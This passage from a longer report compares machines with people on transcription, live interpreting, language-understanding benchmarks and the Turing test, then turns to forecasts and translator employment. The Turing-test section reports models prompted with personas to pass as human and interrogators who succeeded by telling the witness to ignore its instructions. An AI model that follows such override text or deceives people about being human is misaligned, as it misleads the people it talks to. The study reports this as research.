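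IBM also suspected that the first set was too easy for machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the standard training recordings. In a follow-up, Microsoft found that its system had a higher error rate on the four new speakers (7.5%, against 5.9% for the rest). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, also made more errors on those four (7.7% against 6.0%), so the four were probably just harder to understand.

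### Whisper against professional services

The next well-known comparison used a wider range of recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares it with five professional transcription services on 25 English recordings, including broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. Four of the services used only human transcribers, and their error rate was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, had the lowest error rate, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's.

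Twenty-five recordings are too few to show whether a difference of a fraction of a point is real. The result for the fifth service also makes it less clear which human standard to use, because a professional who works with a machine may be harder to match than one who types from scratch.

### The best systems since 2022

Developers now mostly compare their systems with one another's, on test sets that have no human score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes one widely cited ranking. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* gives an error rate of 2.3% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, then the leader, and 4.2% for a later version of Whisper, large-v3. In September 2026 StepAudio 3, from the Chinese company StepFun, took first place with 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top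 non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026).

The 1.7% error rate isn't strictly comparable with the older figures, because Artificial Analysis has since revised its tests. It also doesn't show superhuman accuracy, because the ranking doesn't include a human result, and a careful person might get 1.7% of these words wrong, or far fewer.

*A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares automatic transcripts of 600 clips from American religious radio with human ones. A second person transcribed 100 of the clips. The machine's transcripts differed from the reference by 5.14%, twice the 2.57% difference between the two people's transcripts, though the paper calls this gap modest.

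The true gap may be wider, because both figures include mistakes in the reference. If the two people made the same number of mistakes, and never the same ones, each got about 1.3% of words wrong. Subtracting 1.3% from the machine's 5.14% leaves about 3.9%, three times the human rate. But the software may not have been among the best available.

The type of recording can matter more than the choice of system. *MDM-ASR* (2026) describes two common test sets, LibriSpeech, which is taken from audiobooks, and AMI, which contains about 100 hours of meetings with several speakers. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports error rates of 3.2% on the easier audiobooks and 13.5% on the meetings for a model that transcribes speech as it arrives. When the model processed the audio in pieces half as long, its error rate on meetings rose to 15.3%. The model isn't one of the most accurate, but the fourfold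 difference between audiobooks and meetings shows that a score on the first is a poor guide to accuracy on the second.

There is little evidence on distant microphones. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) compares clean recordings with versions that have room echo, but it includes no human listeners. The echo added 2.3 percentage points to the error rate of Whisper large-v3 and 15.5 points to that of the smallest Whisper model. But large-v3 already got 29% of words wrong on the clean versions, far more than in other tests, so something else about the test must have been hard or faulty.

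Some dictation systems also do badly on whispered speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every system tested had an error rate between 0.8% and 2.5% on normal speech, but four left out between 26% and 32% of whispered words. For one of the four, the main fault was in separate software that detects when somebody is speaking. Relaxing its settings cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, so a product can do much worse than the speech recogniser inside it.

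Most of these results are for English. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages, which may hide large differences between them. Whisper's error rate in a language roughly halved with each 16-fold increase in training data, so the model was much less accurate in languages with few recordings.

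### Listeners and machines in the same noise

The human standard in the 2016 ESPAI was a typical person listening in a noisy place, not a transcriber. Several researchers have since played the same noisy recordings to machines and ordinary listeners. They measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal power, at +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth.

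Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British listeners with two speech recognition systems on English sentences in static-like noise and in pub noise. Some of the speakers wore a cotton face mask. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them. Meta's older wav2vec 2.0 did worse than the listeners. The sentences came without context and were hard to predict, so the systems could not simply guess the words.

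*Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) found a much larger lead for machines. Twenty people transcribed English recordings with signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to +10 dB, and could pause and replay the audio. The table gives the percentage of words correct (100% minus the word error rate).

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
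| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 96.1% | 70.2% |

In noise, the listeners made almost three times as many errors as Nvidia's Parakeet model. The paper describes the listeners only as "from diverse backgrounds", so some may not have been native English speakers. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because they did well on the clean recordings. Unlike wav2vec 2.0, the newer models had trained on large amounts of noisy speech.

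The result for Arabic is less clear. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, mixed sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft and let listeners replay them as often as they liked. Whisper's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing. Ten blind listeners did far better than either, and ten people with hearing loss, who had taken out their hearing aids, did worse.

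Aldholmi's exact figures are unreliable. At −10 dB the overall error rate is 45% for Whisper and 40% for the sighted listeners. But Whisper's rates for the two types of sentence are 25% and 20%, so its overall rate is their sum when it should be their average. The same is true of three of the other four groups. Averaging gives 22.5% for Whisper and 25% for the sighted listeners, which puts Whisper ahead of them, though the blind listeners do best either way.

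Results also differ between tests in English. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes machines as ranging from normal to mildly impaired by the standards of human hearing. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) found that people were significantly more accurate than Google's speech recogniser at writing down New Jersey number plates from damaged radio audio, and that their lead grew as the damage got worse. Number plates are hard for a machine that relies on which words usually go together, because one letter or digit is little help in predicting the next.

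### Accents and dialects

In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran a leading open-source system on recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. The Whisper paper suggests a larger problem with African American English. Whisper's error rate was 19.1% on interviews from a collection of regional African American speech, compared with 3.5% on TED talks. However, TED speakers rehearse and use good microphones, so dialect may account for only part of the difference.

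Neither result shows whether people would have done better, since they may also struggle with an unfamiliar accent. Researchers have to give people the same recordings to separate a machine's weakness from the difficulty of the speech. Aldholmi cites one such test, on second-language English in static-like noise. Only the large Whisper model, one of four systems, matched or beat the human listeners, and only in fairly mild noise.

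Listeners can also accept an accented answer without agreeing on how well the speaker pronounced it. In *CARB* (2026), three English tutors judged the pronunciation in 402 recordings by two accented speakers. All three agreed on 68% of the recordings, and all three wanted a correction on only 6%. The tutors did not transcribe the recordings, so the study provides no human error rate to compare with a machine's.

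Developers acknowledge that accents are still difficult to transcribe. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) lists local accents, competing voices and bad telephone lines among the conditions that make real recordings harder to transcribe than clean ones. The model it announced ranked first for accuracy among 32 live transcription systems.

### Errors that word error rate hides

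Every word counts equally in the word error rate, so an invented 20-word sentence about a drug the patient doesn't take adds only 2 percentage points to the rate for a 1,000-word medical consultation.

Whisper sometimes invents text, particularly when there is noise or no speech. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, the Whisper models left out the fewest words as the noise grew, but added the most. Sometimes they repeated a phrase over and over. In the worst case the word error rate was 2,161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken. A few failures like this can distort an average, so the researchers counted any transcript with more errors than words as 0% correct. That is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but it means the table above doesn't show how bad the worst failures were.

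People and speech recognition systems tend to make different kinds of errors. When Patman and Chodroff's listeners missed something, they often wrote down a fragment of the sentence. Whisper usually produced a complete, grammatical sentence and was more likely than the listeners to fill the gap with something completely wrong. Such errors are harder for a reader to notice than a fragment, which is visibly incomplete. Bar-Hillel had the same worry about smooth machine translation in 1960.

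Machines also get names and numbers wrong. Harrington and colleagues found that the machine often replaced verbs and proper nouns, usually with something that sounded similar. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested for this kind of error with 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and a newer version of Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%, so Parakeet got about 126 more of them wrong.

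These faults alone don't mean that machines are worse than people, who also mishear names and numbers. But two transcripts with the same word error rate may not be equally safe to use.

### Live interpreting

A simultaneous interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking. Machines that do the same usually turn speech into text and then translate the text, and some also read the translation aloud. A mistake in the transcript can carry through to the translation.

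Few tests have compared speech translation systems fairly with interpreters. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, points out that several earlier studies gave the machine a written transcript, so it did not have to recognize speech. Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a real interpreting system and reported human parity from English to Chinese, but they took their human standard from other publications and had no interpreters work on the same speeches.

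In February 2026, Ding compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students at interpreting from English into Chinese. Ding took two passages from a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and two from an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and slowed the recordings by 10%. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived, and they had a live English transcript for half of their performances.

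Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, marked errors of meaning. A major error distorts or omits a key message and counts as 1, while a minor error counts as 0.2. For example, System B made five major errors and ten minor ones in the second passage of the speech, for a score of 7. Lower scores are better, and the number in brackets is how many of the 26 people the machine beat.

| System | Speech, first passage | Speech, second passage | Interview, first passage | Interview, second passage |
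|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

The best machine beat most of the interpreters on the prepared speech. On the interview, the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 for the two passages, far better than any machine. The students averaged 11.8 and 15.7, so the best machine was worse than the average student on the first passage and slightly better on the second. The pattern was the same when Ding compared the machines separately with people who had the live transcript and people who didn't.

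The systems handled context poorly in the interview. Amodei said that "that march has just been constant", meaning the steady progress of AI models, but four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. When he said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all", System B merged the two remarks into a sentence thanking somebody for not making him attend in person. No interpreter made either mistake.

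Better speech recognition would fix only some of this. Faulty recognition caused four of System B's five major errors in the second passage of the speech, but only 18% of its major errors in the first passage of the interview.

Similar totals can also come from different kinds of error. In the second passage of the speech, System B made four major errors of meaning, while the eight best interpreters averaged 1.2. The interpreters left out about six minor details each, and the machine left out none. Ding didn't test how these errors affect listeners, but she argues that distortions may be riskier than omissions, because an omission leaves listeners with less information while a distortion gives them wrong information with no sign that it is wrong.

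The raters also scored the quality of the Chinese from 30 to 90. On the speech, System E averaged 67.5, between the students (65.4) and the professionals (71.2). On the interview, no machine scored higher than any interpreter. Most of the systems reproduced the speaker's hesitations and false starts, which interpreters tend to smooth out.

The test used only one recording of each kind, and the interview was also faster and had two speakers, so the test can't show that preparation made the difference. Both men are native speakers with standard accents, which probably helped the machines. But Ding cites a separate comparison from Polish and English, by Korybski and colleagues (2026), in which professionals also did better than students, and students did better than machines.

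### Delay

Ding scored the final text on each system's screen, so her results don't cover delay or the quality of a synthetic voice. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) measures delay for systems that speak their translations. ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 lagged by 5.3 seconds when translating from English to Chinese, 7.9 seconds to German and 9.4 seconds to Japanese. Meta's SeamlessStreaming lagged by only 2.4 seconds for Japanese, but its translations scored lower on an automatic measure of quality.

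A system that waits longer has more of the sentence to work with, which matters especially for Japanese, where the verb comes at the end. Interpreters face the same trade-off and also trail the speaker by a few seconds. No interpreters worked on these recordings, so there is no way to tell from the figures whether machines are slower than people.

Delay measured in seconds may not capture what users notice. In *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (2026), two senior interpreters rated how well seven colleagues kept up with the speaker in 622 short passages. The ratings depended on other properties of the interpretation as well as on how soon it began. A fair comparison of delay between machines and people would need such ratings for both.

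### Where machines stand in December 2026

By 2024, machines could recognize English speech in noise as well as the typical listener, and the best ones now appear to be clearly ahead. The evidence is weaker for strong accents combined with noise, which the 2016 survey question also required, and people disagree about whether that milestone has been reached. In the one Arabic test described here, machines did about as well as sighted listeners.

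Machines probably match the average working transcriber on clear English recordings, and may have done so since about 2022. Whisper's error rate that year was within a fraction of a percentage point of that of professional services, and by the time of The Decoder's report the leading system made about half as many errors as a later Whisper model. The radio test is the main evidence against parity. No one has made the comparison for meetings with overlapping voices or for most other languages.

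Nobody has shown that machines transcribe speech as well as a careful professional whose work a second person checks. IBM's 2017 test used that standard, and its system did much worse than the transcribers on calls between friends and relatives. Systems have since improved enough that they may have caught up, but the transcribers in the later tests described here took less care.

Professional interpreters still perform better overall. In February 2026 the best system could compete with them at conveying the meaning of a prepared speech in one language pair, but not that of an unscripted interview.

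## Forecasts and test results for language understanding

A rater can check a transcript against the recording and a translation against the original text, but there is no comparable check for understanding. Forecasters instead have to choose a task that seems to require understanding, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and forecast performance on that task. If a machine later succeeds, skeptics can still argue that the task did not require understanding.

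The 1964 RAND panel avoided this problem by defining comprehension in a way that was easy to score but left out much of what people mean by the word. Later researchers tried to design tests that a machine could not pass without understanding.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test than Turing's. Each question is about a pronoun, and the questions come from pairs of nearly identical sentences. His best-known pair is:

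- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The machine gets one of the two sentences and must identify what "it" refers to. In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, because a large object won't fit into a smaller container. In the second it is the suitcase. The sentences differ by only one word, so grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. A program that always chose the nearest noun would answer "suitcase" both times and be right half the time, the same as guessing. Understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen takes the same knowledge of what fits inside what.

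*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the other rules, one of which excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The designers suggested using Google to check how often words occur together, but the rule was hard to apply because Google's results can differ between users and the text it searches keeps changing. Good pairs were also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who produced most of the first set, wrote about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

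The designers assumed people would score close to 100%, and held that a machine would have to do the same to count as human-level. When one researcher tested people in 2015, they averaged about 92%.

Several people predicted how machines would pass the test, but nobody seems to have published a forecast of when. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis, one of the test's designers, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and make no progress on understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told another designer that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test.

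At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score to do so was 57.1%, in 2018. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. This was close to the 92% that people had scored, although the designers had expected people to score 100%. In 2016, past scores showed no trend that could be used to forecast when systems would match people.

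Kocijan's co-authors include Davis and another of the original designers. They now agree with Hofstadter that solving these sentences is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

The next tests were larger and easier to score, and machines passed them quickly.

| Test | Published | Human score | Who set it | Machines passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
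| SQuAD | June 2016 | 82.3% | Crowd workers | January 2018 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | Crowd workers, after brief training | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | Mostly crowd workers | January 2021 |

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. The answer is always a phrase in the passage, so the machine only has to find it. The human score of 82.3% is the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer, and people often lost points by choosing a slightly longer or shorter phrase. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored slightly higher in January 2018, which led to headlines about machines that read better than people. On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, both systems scored about 89%, still below the human score of about 91%. Google's BERT model passed the human score on that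 measure in October 2018.

GLUE combines nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the task that uses Winograd sentences, systems based on BERT did no better in 2018 than a program that always gave the most common answer, but another system scored 89.0% in June 2019. SuperGLUE replaced most of the tasks with harder ones. Its best initial baseline scored almost 20 points below people, and systems from Google and Microsoft closed the gap in 20 months.

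The makers of these three tests didn't predict when machines would pass them, so there is no forecast to compare with the dates.

### MMLU and Steinhardt's forecasters

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), published in September 2020, measures knowledge at least as much as language understanding. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school geography to professional law. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, scored 43.9%.

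MMLU has two human scores. Crowd workers got 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The other score, 89.8%, is an estimate of how a large team of specialists would do if each answered the questions in their own subject, but no such team has taken the test. The estimate is based on the marks of top candidates in real exams where these were available, and on guesses for the rest.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had helped create MMLU, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The table compares its median forecasts with the results.

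| Deadline | Forecast made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2023 | July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

The 2022 result was outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% chance, and the 2023 result was even further from what they expected. They had little incentive to work hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But these problems don't fully explain the errors. Steinhardt paid another group about $2,500 for a forecast on a companion mathematics test, where they could express as much uncertainty as they wanted, and they also expected much slower progress than occurred.

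After the first year, Steinhardt thought that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He changed his mind a year later. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked five sets of forecasts:

1. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Steinhardt himself, roughly level. The 2023 MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his own forecast, so it was a little higher than he expected but no surprise.
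2. AI experts in a separate tournament.
3. "Superforecasters" in the same tournament, generalists with good records on other subjects.
4. Hypermind's forecasters.

He suggests that the experts did well partly because they made formal forecasts with some money at stake, whereas his earlier low opinion came from hallway conversations. Experts who agree to make formal forecasts may also be better at it than those who don't.

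The rankings of the two tournament groups are less certain than the others because those groups forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt therefore judged them against the Metaculus forecast for 2024. The superforecasters had given a 5% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed a certain level. By August 2023, the Metaculus forecast put that chance at 50%. For the level that the experts had given a 5% chance of being exceeded, the Metaculus forecast was 30%.

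Steinhardt had also published his reasoning in 2022, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had expected MMLU scores to rise through general improvements in language models rather than work aimed at the test, and that is how GPT-4 reached 86.4%. He mainly overlooked that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

Some people had a large advantage over all these forecasters. One participant in both contests commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

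In December 2023 Google reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0%, just above the expert estimate. Google had the model generate 32 answers to each question and usually took the most common one. When the model gave a single direct answer, it scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4, so the date when machines passed the expert level depends on which method is used.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

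Most language researchers doubted that larger models would be enough. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people working on natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT's release. It analysed answers from 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

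| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

Respondents misjudged the field's views on scaling more than on any other question in the survey. They thought almost half of the field believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. Half of them agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammars, would be necessary for some important problems, but they had underestimated support for this older approach. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of the latest large models had not reflected what most researchers thought.

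Confidence did not predict accuracy. The few people who said they were completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 percentage points, slightly more than any other group.

The statement was about "any important real-world problem" and techniques that already existed in 2022, so somebody could expect rapid progress from scaling and still disagree with it. ChatGPT therefore did not prove the other 83% wrong. But the answers on linguistic structure can be compared with later systems, and those that now lead in translation and question answering have no built-in grammar.

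Researchers were evenly split on whether a text-only model could understand language, and they were aware of the split. Overall, 51% agreed that it could, with agreement at 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. The overall figure may be too high, because Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that could also use images or other kinds of data. Respondents chose their own definition of "understand", so part of the disagreement may have been about what the word means.

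### Turing's forecast and the 2029 bet

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was only a prediction. To pass the test, a machine would have to fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does.

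Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is the subject of a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee, made up of one member for each side and a third chosen by those two, appoints three judges and three human competitors. Each judge interviews the machine and each of the three people by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.

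The machine must then meet two conditions to pass. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A machine exactly as convincing as the people could fail by chance, because one of the four candidates has to rank last.

The rules specify details that Turing left open, such as how long the questioning should last. Other contests have used their own rules, and in 2014 the organisers of one announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed, although accepting the result would have helped his side of the bet, and that he predicted a long period of such claims.

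### The study by Jones and Bergen

The best evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint released in March 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a 15-minute test with another 205 people.

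Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
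|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance, so its score should be about 50% or higher. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored above 50%, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. The result for Llama among students is weaker, because a score of 45% over 108 games is compatible with a true rate as low as 36%. The students may have had some ability to detect it.

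Turing's forecast came true no later than early 2025, about 25 years after he expected. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 27% of games when it was given a persona and in 64% when it was not, both below the 70% maximum he had forecast.

The persona made a large difference, so the result is limited as evidence of understanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Witnesses seemed more human when they didn't know something. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence.

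Results also vary between tests. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a language model that passed in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. But it also cites another version of the test that produced different results from Jones and Bergen's, and one among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about the physical experience.

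### Whether the study would win the bet

Kurzweil would not win the bet on the basis of this study, because its interrogators had at most 15 minutes for two conversations and the bet requires two hours with each candidate. The median conversation in the longer test had 22 messages. At that pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176, giving a judge far more chance to notice a contradiction.

The judges would also be different. Jones and Bergen recruited people with no special training, but the bet's committee could appoint experts. The interrogators who did best in the study typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, and an expert would know to try both. But a team that entered a machine for the bet could prepare it for such tricks. The machine could also use a persona, since the rules allow every candidate to invent a life history.

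There is little evidence on whether more time would help interrogators. In the five-minute games, they did better against Llama when the conversation lasted longer, but in the 15-minute test, interrogators couldn't identify either modern model more often than chance. Metaculus forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030.

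### Answering questions and writing essays

The 2016 ESPAI respondents expected machines to beat an expert with internet access at answering easily searchable factual questions by about 2023, and to answer harder questions and write a good history essay by about 2026. None of the tests above matches those milestones. SQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, and MMLU is multiple choice, with four options per question.

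A closer match for the factual questions is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has over 4,000 short questions with a single correct answer, and OpenAI left out those that its models always got right. GPT-4o scored 38% from memory, but a version that could search the web scored 90% in March 2025. That was slightly below the result for a person with internet access. OpenAI had another hired trainer, who was not an expert on each topic, look up the answers to 1,000 of the questions, and 94.4% of the trainer's answers matched the reference. Systems have improved a great deal since then and have probably closed this gap. But the milestone requires them to beat an expert, and no published test appears to have compared them with one.

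For open-ended questions, the best evidence is from medicine. In 2023 Google had doctors compare its Med-PaLM 2 model's answers to 1,066 health questions from the public with answers by other doctors, who could consult reference works. The doctors judging the answers preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. That meets the survey's standard in medicine, but the survey's question covered every subject.

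The evidence on essays is older than many of the forecasts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-4 got 5, the top mark, in US history and 4 in world history. Essays count for 40% of the mark in both, and multiple-choice and short-answer questions make up the rest, so the marks don't measure the quality of the essays alone. GPT-4 got only 2 in each of the two English exams, which also include essays.

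In a German study later in 2023, teachers rated ChatGPT's essays on 90 topics higher than essays that high-school students had posted on a website for feedback. The topics were not specifically historical, and students who ask for help online may not be typical. Still, the two results together suggest that a machine could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, when the ESPAI's pooled forecast still put this in 2026 or later.

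The milestone also requires the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. These search for passages copied from existing texts, but a language model usually writes new sentences. The 2016 question didn't mention the separate software that tries to recognise AI writing.

### Whether passing the tests shows understanding

Machines have sometimes passed a test by using a shortcut. In 2017 two Stanford researchers, Robin Jia and Percy Liang, added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. The sentence used words similar to the question's but did not answer it. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, but by much less. The systems had apparently learned to look for a phrase near words that matched the question, which worked well on the original passages.

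A model may also have seen the test questions during training. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data in 2020, it found 132 of the 273 Winograd sentences that researchers commonly use. The model scored only 2.6 points lower on the sentences that the check had not flagged. But such checks look for matching strings of words, so they can miss a web page that discusses the same example in different words. Models may also have seen MMLU questions during training, since many came from practice exams that were free online.

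Jones and Bergen point out that the Turing test is less open to both problems because the interrogator can ask anything and follow up on weak answers. However, most interrogators don't ask difficult questions, which weakens the test.

The best reply to Hofstadter's objection is that recent models were not built for these tests. He expected engineers to solve one narrow kind of sentence with tricks that would be useless elsewhere. That fits the 2019 systems, which had extra training on Winograd-style problems. But GPT-4 set its MMLU record with five sample questions in the prompt and no training on the task. It could also translate, write essays and answer questions about an unfamiliar document. A separate trick for each of these is much less plausible than a trick for pronouns. General ability doesn't rule out serious gaps, however, since the leading systems mistranslated the sentence about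 the two record-holding nurses.

Some critics would not accept any test score as proof of understanding. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning connects words to things outside language, so a system trained only on text cannot learn it. Developers now train leading models on images and sound as well, which weakens the argument as applied to those models but would not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires a body or conscious experience.

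If understanding means using language correctly across a wide range of new situations, today's systems understand a great deal, and further tests can show where they fail. If it means experiencing what the words describe, no test of written answers could establish it, so no one could ever score a forecast of when machines will understand language.

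## What the use of translation and transcription systems shows

Human translators' employment depends on how well machines translate, how much people want translated and how good a translation they will pay for, so it can fall before machines match professionals or hold up long afterwards. Readers still often use it to judge forecasts about machine translation. For example, Michigan Public (2024), an American public radio station, reported that computers had translated well between major languages for quite a while, yet "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived".

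### Official counts and projections

The US government counts interpreters and translators together. They held 68,200 jobs in 2016. Slator reported an official projection that this number would grow 18%, to 80,300, by 2026. The table compares later counts with a straight line from the 2016 count to the 2026 projection.

| Year | On the projected line | Official count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76,700 | 78,300 |
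| 2024 | 77,900 | 75,300 |
| 2025 | 79,100 | 73,900 |

The 2023 count comes from a later Slator report, the 2024 count from O*NET's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and the 2025 count from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*.

Employment in the occupation was above the projection in 2023 and about 5,000 jobs below it two years later. Freelancers seem to account for the whole decline. Self-employment fell from 32% of jobs in 2023 to 28% in 2025, or from roughly 25,100 jobs to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed near 53,200. These counts are estimates from rounded percentages and cover a short period, but the pattern is plausible because a client can stop sending work to a freelancer without dismissing anyone.

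The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of interpreters and translators will grow 2% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. One of its reasons is that computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do in most cases". That is out of date for several widely used languages, judging by the recent WMT results. The projection could still prove right, because the bureau also expects more demand for sign language interpreters, who are included in the total. A stable total could also hide a decline in written translation.

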